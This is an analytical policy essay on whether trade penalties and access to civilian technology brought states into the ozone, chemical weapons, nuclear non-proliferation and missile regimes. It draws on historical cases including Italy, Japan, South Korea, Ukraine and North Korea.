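Lundberg and colleagues instead looked for the effect of trade in regional trade agreements, many of which now contain clauses on the environment. Using a World Bank database of what these clauses require, they found 44 agreements that required members to control ozone-destroying chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The first two, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, took effect in 1994. Twenty-five of the 44 included the United States, the EU or Canada.

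They then tested whether these agreements made countries ratify the ozone amendments sooner. For each year, they counted how many trade agreements a country belonged to and how many ozone clauses those agreements contained. They used these counts to estimate the chance that a country which had not yet ratified an amendment would do so that year. They ran two versions of the model, and their preferred version also allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year. Both kinds of exposure went with faster ratification:

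| Amendment | Rise in the yearly chance of ratifying with a trade agreement | Further rise with ozone clauses |
|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These increases are proportional, so if a country had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying the Copenhagen Amendment in a given year, ozone clauses would raise that chance to between 13 and 28 per cent. The ranges are wide because the two versions of the model often gave different estimates. The estimates for ozone clauses were statistically strong in the preferred version but less reliable in the other.

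Lundberg and colleagues attribute the link they found with ordinary trade agreements to the threat of lost trade. A country that has just opened its markets to members has more to lose from the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members, so the ban should put more pressure on it to join.

The study is still fairly weak evidence that trade pressure brings states into a treaty. The researchers left out the original Protocol because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement had an ozone clause. The London and Copenhagen amendments also came before the first clauses, and the researchers think the estimates for these mostly reflect countries that ratified late. A government that is becoming more open to the world might sign trade agreements and ratify environmental treaties at about the same time, without one causing the other. Controlling for lasting differences between countries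 does not rule this out, because a government's openness can change over time. Every country eventually ratified all four amendments, so the study can only show what made countries ratify sooner.

The same paper makes a firmer claim about compliance. It compares trade agreements with and without ozone clauses, following countries from three years before signing to three years after. The sample covers 265 agreements and 874 of these seven-year periods. After countries signed an agreement without an ozone clause, their CFC consumption was still below their limits, but by about 980 tonnes less on average than before. After they signed an agreement with a clause, consumption fell further below the limit.

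A trade agreement's clause on CFCs and halons worked just as well when countries could not enforce it through the agreement's dispute procedure. Lundberg and colleagues suggest this is because most countries were already within their limits, so there was nothing to punish, and because the Montreal Protocol was binding anyway. The protocol's own penalties are mild. The strongest is to suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals, and by 2022 members had never used it. Governments report their own consumption figures, so the study would miss secret production, such as the production behind the CFC emissions that scientists later detected from China.

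Trade also shifted some emissions to chemicals the treaty did not yet control. When a country's limit on one group of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by 1 per cent, its emissions of HFCs, one of the uncontrolled groups, rose by about 0.2 per cent. Trade agreements made this increase larger, and ozone clauses in those agreements did not reduce it.

### Trade rules for chemicals that could become weapons

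The Chemical Weapons Convention has different trade rules for each of its three schedules:

| List | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no uses outside weapons | No trade, from the treaty's start on 29 April 1997 |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Exports needed an end-use certificate for three years, then no trade in either direction from 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial uses | Exports need an end-use certificate |

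Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, an end-use certificate is a promise from the importing government that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and that nobody will pass them on to another country. It also names the users and gives the quantities. The convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* requires the same certificate for exports of those chemicals. Members were supposed to consider stricter rules for them after five years, in 2002, but they have kept the certificates.

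Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no market, so the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals mattered most. Thiodiglycol, a typical Schedule 2 chemical, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard agent in a single step (Senate Republican Policy Committee, *Important Questions Remain*, 1997). Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention has no general exemption for a non-member that follows its rules.

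### Lost exports and the US Senate

Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the United States had insisted on the trade penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush. They were meant for states with suspected weapons programmes, but in 1997 the United States risked facing them itself, because the convention was about to take effect and it had signed in 1993 but not ratified.

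A first attempt at ratification had failed the previous year. After weeks of criticism of the treaty, party leaders cancelled a planned vote on 12 September 1996 (Congressional Record, *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1996). The administration tried again in the spring, and lost exports became one of its main arguments. The White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC* warned that restrictions meant to pressure rogue states would fall on American chemical companies and put $600 million a year in sales at risk.

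The figure came from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 190 companies. Its president, Frederick Webber, had to defend it at a hearing on 15 April, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, pointed out that the association had first said companies would lose up to $600 million in exports, then cut its upper estimate to $227 million. Webber conceded that the record needed correcting and said the right figure was $500 million to $600 million for exports and imports together.

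Helms also claimed that a single pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of the exports at risk, and that American companies sold it mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty. If so, those sales would have been safe as long as both the United States and its customers stayed out of the treaty. Webber could not say whether Helms was right. He promised an analysis, but it was not available when the committee printed the hearing record.

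The Republican Policy Committee calculated that the $227 million in lost exports was about 0.38 per cent of US chemical exports. It added that American companies could probably replace most of the imports that the ban would cut off, which might eventually make up for the lost exports. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper opposing the treaty (Spring 1996), estimated that joining would directly cost businesses up to $200 million a year. On these figures, the companies might have been better off outside the treaty, because only part of the $227 million in sales would have been profit.

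The large chemical companies disagreed. Webber said that only about 200 plants would face both paperwork and regular inspections, and he called the trade at risk "the tip of the iceberg". In a letter that a supporter quoted on the Senate floor, the heads of 53 companies worried about their standing as the world's preferred supplier. The association had worked on the treaty for close to 20 years and helped write its inspection rules, so it supported the treaty before the trade threat existed, though the threat gave it a concrete argument to make to senators.

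Opponents used the industry's interest in exports against it. Spring suggested that the association might support the treaty because it hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Helms argued that the association spoke for big companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses, many of them small. Despite the industry's correction, a speaker in the Senate was still citing a loss of $600 million a year on 23 April, eight days after Webber's testimony (Congressional Record, 1997).

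The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and the United States became the 75th country to ratify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. It is hard to say how many of those votes the trade argument won. Chuck Hagel, a Republican who was undecided at the hearing, told Webber that commerce mattered far less to him than national security. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, supported the treaty after President Clinton promised him in writing, on the day of the vote, that he would be ready to withdraw from it if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology.

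The United States was also giving up less than it might seem. Senator Jon Kyl, an opponent, noted in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention* that American law already required the country to destroy its chemical weapons, with or without the treaty. The Senate was therefore mostly deciding whether to accept inspections and paperwork. Losing a few hundred million dollars in trade could plausibly affect that decision, but it would have mattered much less if the country had still wanted its weapons.

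### Did states join before the trade deadline?

Only a small rush of states joined shortly before the Schedule 2 ban took effect in April 2000, which suggests that the ban was not a strong reason to join. About half a dozen states joined between February and April, including Colombia and Malaysia. About a dozen joined over the whole year, compared with about eight in 1999 and four in 2001.

The larger rush came in April 1997, just before the treaty took effect. About a dozen states, including China, ratified in the few days after the Senate vote, bringing the membership to 87. States that ratified by then could take part in the first decisions on how the inspectorate would work and have their citizens considered for jobs in it. More than 25 other states joined between 2003 and 2005. The trade ban had already been in force for several years, but the members' organised campaign to recruit the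 remaining states and help them draft the necessary laws was new.

Most of the states that mattered had also joined long before the deadline. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, Amy Smithson's early 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, lists them. China and India had already declared past or present weapons facilities to the inspectors, and Russia, Iran and Pakistan had joined in November 1997. These governments knew the trade ban was coming, and it may have influenced them, but they had stronger reasons to join. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and Pakistan had just learned that India had a stockpile.

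Smithson counted about two dozen countries that probably had a chemical weapons capability. Only five of them had neither signed nor joined the Chemical Weapons Convention: North Korea, Syria, Egypt, Iraq and Libya. She expected the trade ban to cut them off from useful chemicals, but none of the five joined before the ban started. Years later, Libya joined after a disarmament deal, Iraq after an invasion, and Syria after a threat of air strikes. Egypt and North Korea still haven't joined, and neither has Israel, which signed but never ratified.

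These countries had little trade for the ban to cut off. Iraq was already under a UN trade embargo, and North Korea had few trading partners to lose. The main chemical exporters had also coordinated their export controls since 1985 through an informal body, the Australia Group, and refused to supply suspected weapons programmes. Joining the treaty would not necessarily have changed that, and a government that expected its suppliers to refuse it either way had no commercial reason to join. William Reinsch, the official in charge of American export controls, said at the Senate hearing that the United States would not have to relax its controls on Iran or Libya even if they ratified.

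These states stayed out mostly for security reasons. Syria saw its chemical weapons as an answer to Israel's nuclear ones. Egypt has long said that it will not join until Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel cites hostile neighbours. Trade limits on ink solvents were unlikely to change any of their decisions.

### The treaty with no trade ban

Like the chemical convention, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectorate and does not ban trade with non-members. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) noted that the biological convention had no means of verification. It still has almost 190 members, a few short of the chemical convention's 193.

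A treaty can therefore attract nearly every state without trade limits, at least if joining does not expose governments to much scrutiny. A state could join the Biological Weapons Convention and keep a secret weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must let inspectors into factories and pay to destroy their stockpiles, so getting as many states to join required greater benefits or stronger threats.

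The chemical convention also gained members much faster, reaching about 140 within eight years of opening for signature, while the biological convention took about 25 years. The trade ban may have contributed, but the two treaties differed in other ways. The biological convention opened during the Cold War and had no staff to recruit members or help them write laws. The chemical convention opened just after the Cold War ended and has had a permanent organization since 1997.

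By 1991, North Korea, Libya and Iraq had all joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections or trade restrictions. All three then refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though refusing would cut off their access to some chemicals. They evidently minded inspections and the loss of their weapons more than a trade ban of that size.

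## Does access to civilian technology bring states into weapons restrictions?

The chemical and ozone treaties restricted trade with non-members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) instead promised its members help with nuclear power, which many governments around 1970 expected to become a main source of electricity. The treaty now has about 190 members, and proposals for an "NPT for AI" copy its offer of civilian technology in return for accepting restrictions. But for two decades states outside the NPT could often buy the same reactors, so access to them may not be why states joined.

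### What the treaty exchanges

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, these members also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

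In return for non-nuclear states forgoing nuclear weapons, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept that promise. Article V offered members cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Some engineers then hoped to dig canals and harbours with such explosions, but no member ever took up the offer.

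Article IV is vague about what members will receive. It sets no amounts or deadlines and does not oblige any country to sell a particular reactor. The treaty also lets members export nuclear equipment to non-members, as long as the IAEA can inspect the material involved. Its terms therefore do not reserve civilian technology for members.

The negotiators may not have seen the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) cites Dane Swango's study of diplomatic records, which found no such shared understanding during the negotiations. Swango also concluded that the United States was unwilling to use its nuclear fuel to force states to join.

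### How suppliers tied access to inspections

In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor in exchange for a promise of peaceful use, without inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test on 18 May 1974. After the test, suppliers gradually asked more of states outside the treaty:

| Rule | What a non-member had to open to inspectors |
|---|---|
| NPT, from 1970 | What it imported, and the material it made with it |
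| US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 | All its nuclear facilities, if it wanted American exports |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992 | All its nuclear facilities, if it wanted exports from any member of the group |
| Exception for India, 2008 | The facilities India classed as civilian |

Under the first of these rules, a non-member could import an inspected reactor and build other plants without inspection, while a member had to declare everything. Roberto Ducci, a senior Italian diplomat, still argued in February 1975 that Italy would be better off outside the treaty because it would face fewer inspections.

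The American act of 1978 closed this gap for American exports, but buyers could go elsewhere. When the act stopped the United States from fuelling a power station it had built at Tarapur in India, France took over the supply. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell reactors and more sensitive technology to Brazil, another non-member. The main exporters began meeting as the Nuclear Suppliers Group that same year, but according to Verdier they then stopped meeting for thirteen years. They agreed to require inspection of all facilities only in 1992.

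Even the 1992 rule did not require a buyer to join the NPT. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection of all their facilities in a 1991 agreement with each other and the IAEA. This satisfied the suppliers, though Argentina did not join the treaty until 1995 and Brazil until 1998. Still, a state that had accepted full inspections had already made most of the concessions the treaty required, so it had less reason to stay out.

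### American pressure on Italy and Japan

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons credits American influence with creating, expanding and maintaining the NPT. She argues that most states adhere to it because of decades of painstaking work by the US government, which had many ways to persuade them because the US was the most powerful country of the nuclear age (summarised in NTI's *Rebecca Davis Gibbons*). On this view, a reactor sale is only one of the things the US could offer or withhold.

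The records O'Mahoney examined on Italy and Japan support part of this account. Both countries had signed the treaty but were slow to ratify it, and at first the United States did not push them. President Richard Nixon ordered in 1969 that nobody should pressure other countries to join, and in January 1972 he told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan "might take its time" and so keep potential enemies worried. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, privately repeated the advice. The State Department began trying to persuade Italy and Japan only after India's test.

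Italy wanted more nuclear power because of the 1973 oil embargo. American officials hinted that countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would find it harder to buy nuclear materials, and they linked ratification to loans for new Italian power stations. Canada was more direct. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, the Canadians would promise only to consider supplying uranium, and only after Italy had ratified.

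Italian officials looked for a way to accept inspections without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An inspection agreement between the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community applied only while the community's members belonged to the NPT, so Italy asked for a waiver. The Americans and Europeans refused. Italy ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975, and Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained privately that Italy's uranium suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

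In Japan, supporters of ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty argued that the country might otherwise lose its supply of American nuclear fuel. That argument weakened in June 1974, when the United States announced plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Japanese opponents cited the plans as proof that access did not depend on the treaty.

The United States later demanded inspection of all facilities in both countries, and Israel backed away from the deal. The sale to Egypt also stalled. After the suppliers' first meeting in London in November 1975, Japanese industry became convinced that future supplies depended on the NPT, and Japan ratified in June 1976. Japan was also negotiating inspection terms with the IAEA, so access was not the only issue. President Gerald Ford and Kissinger had to assure the Japanese government that the United States now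 wanted Japan to join.

### South Korea's reactors

South Korea signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature but did not ratify it for almost seven years. Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, uses Korean, Canadian and American archives to argue that South Korea ratified to secure a reactor sale from Canada. Many scholars have instead credited American pressure.

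South Korea's President Park Chung Hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s because he doubted that the United States would keep protecting his country. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes the plan, which relied on Canada for a CANDU power reactor and an NRX research reactor, and on France for the reprocessing technology to extract plutonium from used fuel. CANDU reactors run on natural uranium, so South Korea would not need American enriched fuel. Operators can also refuel them without shutting them down, which makes it harder for inspectors to keep track of the plutonium.

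Canada was initially keen to sell. Its ambassador asked about the NPT in August 1973, and the acting foreign minister told him there were no immediate plans to ratify it. The talks continued anyway, and by early May 1974 the agreement was almost ready to sign.

India's test then caused an outcry in Canada. In June the Canadians demanded stricter terms and warned that a loan of about 570 million Canadian dollars would be difficult without them. South Korea's foreign minister said in November that he "might" ask his government to ratify if the sale depended on it. On 12 December the Canadian cabinet left ratification out of its conditions, partly for fear of losing the sale to the United States, but a week later it decided to require ratification.

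On 20 January 1975, Canada's ambassador said his government would reconsider the sale if South Korea refused to ratify. Three days later, Korean ministers and officials agreed to recommend ratification. Park approved it on 7 March, and the National Assembly, which he controlled, ratified the treaty on 19 March.

The known dates fit the Canadian explanation much better than the American one, although American pressure may have left no record. Accounts that credit the United States often cite a resolution in Congress to delay a loan for another South Korean reactor. A senator introduced that resolution only on 7 March, the day Park made his decision, and Jang found that Congress had not passed it, contrary to some scholars' claims. In January, American officials had told Canada that they had taken no specific steps to make their own dealings with South Korea depend on ratification. Yoon (2008),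 in The Korea Times, also reports that Canada would export the reactor only if South Korea ratified.

South Korea did not get everything it wanted by joining. Canada never sold it the research reactor, and the two governments signed the CANDU agreement only in January 1976. By then South Korea had given up the French reprocessing plant. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that this took strong American pressure and help from Canada and France. The weapons programme continued until December 1976, 21 months after ratification.

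The promise of a reactor therefore made South Korea join when it did, but its government wanted the reactor partly for the weapons programme it was supposed to be giving up. (Researchers disagree about how far civilian nuclear aid has spread the ability to make weapons.)

### Who joined early and who joined late

Three cases cannot explain why about 190 states joined. Statistical studies cover many more countries, but most measure security and wealth better than access to technology. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar's *Leaders and Laggards* (2004) examined when and why countries joined. According to O'Mahoney, it considered the combined effect of a dangerous neighbourhood and a defence pact, and that of industrial development and energy needs.

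Verdier models what the nuclear powers should offer other states and concludes that the most efficient approach combines uniform terms with separate deals, which waste less money but take more negotiating. Under this approach, states that lose little by giving up nuclear weapons join on the treaty's ordinary terms, and those that lose more get a separate offer. The nuclear powers exclude and penalise the states that would lose most.

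He puts Mexico, Peru and Senegal among the states that needed only the treaty, which gave them access to American fuel for research reactors and other peaceful uses. Countries under American or Soviet protection are in the middle group. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out despite everything on offer.

Verdier then tested parts of the model on 157 countries, 151 of which had ratified. He estimated how various conditions changed the chance that a country still outside the treaty would join at a given time:

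| Condition | Change in the chance of ratifying |
|---|---|
| A long-running military rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| A defence guarantee from a superpower | 71% higher |
| Income per person well above average (by one standard deviation) | 35% lower |
| American aid per person well above average (by one standard deviation) | 4% higher |

These results suggest that security mattered more than aid. The effect of income also fits poorly with the idea that access was the main attraction, because richer countries generally had more use for nuclear power stations. Verdier's explanation is that richer countries could more easily afford nuclear weapons and so gave up more by joining.

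The security results depend on how he treats Latin America. In his first version of the model, neither rivalry nor defence guarantees had a statistically reliable effect. Both did once he separated out the members of the Rio Pact, an American-led defence treaty. Those members ratified the NPT more slowly than other countries, and he has no ready explanation for the delay. One possibility is that Latin America already had its own treaty banning nuclear weapons, signed in 1967, so the NPT added less.

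Verdier's closest test of whether access matters compares how many countries joined in different periods. On average, fewer joined each year between 1977 and 1991, when suppliers were divided and inspections were weak, and more joined once supplier cooperation and inspections had improved. That fits the idea that states join when suppliers can withhold something from outsiders. But the Cold War ended at about the same time as these improvements, and the United States had tightened its own export rules in 1978, early in the period when fewer countries joined.

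Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) looked at whether NPT members received more nuclear technology. He found that on average membership made no difference, or even made a country less likely to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement. O'Mahoney replies that averages may miss the threats that worked. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified before any supplier cut them off, so the data would not show what they would have lost by refusing. This objection is reasonable, but it applies only to the states that suppliers threatened. If most members got no more technology than outsiders did, access probably was not why most of them joined.

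*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the bargain and the threats depended on each other. The superpowers had to work together to coerce some states, and they could manage this only because most others complied voluntarily. The paper compiles data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and finds support for the theory. The theory fits Verdier's division of states fairly well, but it leaves out suppliers such as Canada, which put the decisive pressure on South Korea despite being neither a superpower nor a nuclear-armed state.

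### Rockets and the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime offers a second test. Seven Western governments created it informally in 1987, without a treaty. Members coordinate their export controls, which are strictest for rockets that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The controls also cover rockets that launch satellites, because they share much of their technology with missiles.

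The regime's rules do not entitle members to technology. The United States provided the main inducements. A 1990 law let it penalise foreign companies that traded in missile technology, but largely exempted exports approved by a member government. In 1993 the Clinton administration said it would consider selling controlled parts to members' civilian space programmes, case by case. The administration generally expected new members to give up military missiles above the limit unless they were recognised nuclear powers under the NPT.

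| Country and year it joined | What it gave up | What it received or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1993 | The Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km | Cooperation with NASA, which launched Argentine scientific satellites |
| Brazil, 1995 | Long-range military missiles | Kept its satellite launcher, and later joined the International Space Station project |
| South Africa, 1995 | A long-range missile and the satellite launcher based on it | American support for its membership, and later a NASA launch for a university satellite |
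| Ukraine, 1998 | The sale of turbines for Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant | More access to the satellite launch market and a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, while keeping its short-range missiles |

The link between membership and commercial access is clearest in Ukraine's case. Its factories had built many of the Soviet Union's largest missiles and needed new customers. A joint venture with Boeing began launching satellites on Ukrainian rockets in 1999, and in 2000 the United States lifted its limits on Ukraine's commercial launches. These deals were separate from the earlier deals over the Soviet warheads on Ukrainian soil. Ukrainians later complained that American help for Kharkiv, which had lost the turbine contract, was disappointing.

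Argentina and South Africa probably gave up their rocket programs less for the reward than because the programs had become less valuable to them. Argentina had developed the Condor missile with Egyptian and Iraqi partners, but by 1991 Iraq was under embargo and Argentina's new government wanted better relations with Washington. South Africa's launcher had poor commercial prospects, and the country was ending both apartheid and its regional wars. American pressure and the offer of membership may have been decisive in both cases, but neither government badly needed what it gave up.

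Brazil received less than it had hoped. It kept its launcher program, but the United States still would not help it build the rocket. A proposed agreement in 2000 would have allowed launches of American satellites from Brazil's Alcântara base but barred Brazil from spending the income on its own rocket. Brazil's Congress did not approve it, and a revised agreement took effect only in 2019. By then Brazil had cancelled the launcher, which never reached orbit. An explosion on the launch pad in 2003 had killed 21 people.

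### India's exception

India developed nuclear weapons outside the NPT and tested them again in 1998. Ten years later, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, to inspectors and repeated its voluntary pledge not to test. It kept its weapons and the right to make material for more of them. The exemption allowed India to buy uranium and reactors from abroad, and it later signed supply deals with countries including Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia.

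Some NPT members complained that India was getting the benefits of the treaty without its main obligation. Many of them had long felt that suppliers were giving them less than Article IV promised, especially for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. In 2010 the United States agreed on arrangements for India to reprocess American-supplied fuel. South Korea, a member since 1975, did not get comparable permission when it renewed its agreement with Washington in 2015. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 while seeking power reactors, but construction of its first nuclear power station did not begin until 2022.

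Supporters of the exception could say that it brought inspectors into Indian reactors that had been closed to them. In that sense the offer of trade still worked, but it led India to accept partial inspections rather than join the NPT. India now has even less reason to join, since it would have to give up its weapons in return for trade that it mostly already has.

Nearly every state had already joined the treaty when the exception was made, so it cannot show whether such a deal discourages other states from joining. No member has left over it. Its clearest effect was on Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, which asked for the same terms and did not get them. China kept building power reactors in Pakistan anyway, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004.

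## What has persuaded states to give up weapons or weapons programmes?

Unlike India, which got reactors while keeping its weapons, a few governments have given up weapons they held or programmes that might have produced them. This was a far bigger sacrifice than most NPT members made. Other states offered them fuel, money, sanctions relief and promises of security, and sometimes threatened to attack them.

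### Japan and the naval limits of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. At a conference in Washington in February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The reference publisher EBSCO and the U.S. Navy give the limits:

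| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, each | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The five governments also scrapped older ships and cancelled most of those they were building. Japan had to abandon its plan for a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers.

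Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which they thought would be enough to defend Japan against a fleet crossing the Pacific. The US Navy had made a similar calculation, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so the American delegation insisted on 60 per cent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, overruled his officers and accepted the lower figure. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return. Japanese moderates also feared what an arms race would do to the economy.

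In return for accepting the lower ratio, Katō got Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. A fleet far from home needs defended harbours for fuel and repairs, so the promise made American ships less dangerous to Japan. It also covered outlying Japanese islands such as Formosa (now Taiwan), but Japan could still use its bases at home.

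Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy writes that the delegates thought the naval limits were tied to alliances and territory, but put these subjects in separate treaties. In one, the United States, Britain, France and Japan agreed to respect each other's Pacific possessions and consult in a dispute. This treaty replaced Japan's alliance with Britain, which had worried the Americans. In another, the signatories promised all countries equal commercial access to China. Japan lost an ally and accepted limits on its ambitions in China, so these treaties probably reassured the United States more than they rewarded Japan.

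Japan kept to the agreement while its leaders valued saving money and good relations with the United States. Naval officers who resented the ratio gained influence in the 1930s, and Japan demanded equality. When the other powers refused, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired two years later. Article XIX expired too, but the Americans could not build bases quickly, and Guam was still almost undefended when Japan captured it in December 1941.

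### Ukraine's warheads and Russia's reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, describes how the United States and Russia persuaded Ukraine to part with them. Ukraine's parliament had already declared in 1990 that the country would not have nuclear weapons, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster. But its government would not give up the warheads for nothing. It had four questions, and the final deal answered each of them:

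| What Ukraine asked | What it got |
|---|---|
| What would protect it without the weapons? | Written assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain |
| Who would pay for the uranium in the warheads? | Russia, by supplying fuel for Ukrainian power stations |
| Who would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers? | The United States, with at least $175 million |
| How would the warheads be eliminated? | Russia would dismantle them while Ukrainian experts watched |

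Ukraine and Russia had tried to settle the transfer of Ukraine's nuclear warheads between themselves, but a deal in September 1993 collapsed almost at once. American officials then took a larger part, and the three presidents signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, while Russia would simultaneously send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The Russian atomic energy ministry was short of cash, so the United States advanced it $60 million to get started.

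Neither side had to trust the other very far. If Russia had taken the first 200 warheads and then stopped sending fuel, Ukraine would still have had about 1,700. Ukraine had already learned the value of keeping some warheads. By May 1992 it had let Russia remove all its tactical (short-range) warheads, about 2,500, without agreeing on payment, and it got compensation for them only because it still had the strategic ones. Russia agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, but insisted on promising this in a private letter so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same.

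The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994, and the last arrived in Russia by the deadline of 1 June 1996. A dispute over the debt nearly stopped the final shipment, but the two governments settled it. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001. By then the country was among the largest recipients of American aid and had a formal partnership with NATO.

### What the Budapest assurances promised

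The security part of the deal was much weaker. Ukraine asked for a treaty guaranteeing its security, and American officials refused. English distinguishes a "guarantee" from an "assurance", but Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both. The Americans therefore stated for the negotiating record that the word meant only "assurance", and the other two delegations agreed.

The United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine against a conventional invasion, and Russia could veto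 Security Council action.

Very little in the assurances to Ukraine was new. James Baker, the US secretary of state when the talks began, had worried that other former Soviet republics would want assurances too, so his officials collected promises that the United States would be making to Ukraine anyway, as a fellow member of a European security conference and of the NPT. Ukraine still found them useful, because a document naming Ukraine strengthened its claim to be a sovereign state.

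Russia broke these promises when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It also refused to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested in 2014. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) also blames the other signatories for not doing enough to stop Russia. The United States and Britain did impose sanctions and later sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons, which was more than the memorandum required.

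Ukraine could not trade its warheads for the assurances in instalments, as it did for the fuel. It needed the assurances to last for decades, but after June 1996 it had no warheads left to withhold if Russia broke its word. Foreign troops in Ukraine or membership of a military alliance might have strengthened the assurances, but nobody offered either.

### North Korea's frozen reactors

The United States also compensated North Korea in stages, under the Agreed Framework signed in October 1994. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium, a plant to extract it, and two larger reactors under construction. It had announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

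North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and the extraction plant, stop building the larger reactors, and let inspectors monitor the site. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern reactors that were less suited to making weapons material. It also promised to give formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea, and both sides agreed to move towards normal relations.

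The hardest steps were due last. North Korea did not have to account fully for the plutonium it had already made until much of the first new reactor was complete, and it could keep its old facilities until both new reactors were finished. Both sides fell behind. Congress was reluctant to fund the oil, most American sanctions stayed until 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly begun to acquire equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb.

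American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. North Korea could move this quickly because it had not destroyed anything. About 8,000 used fuel rods were still in storage at Yongbyon, and it extracted the plutonium from them.

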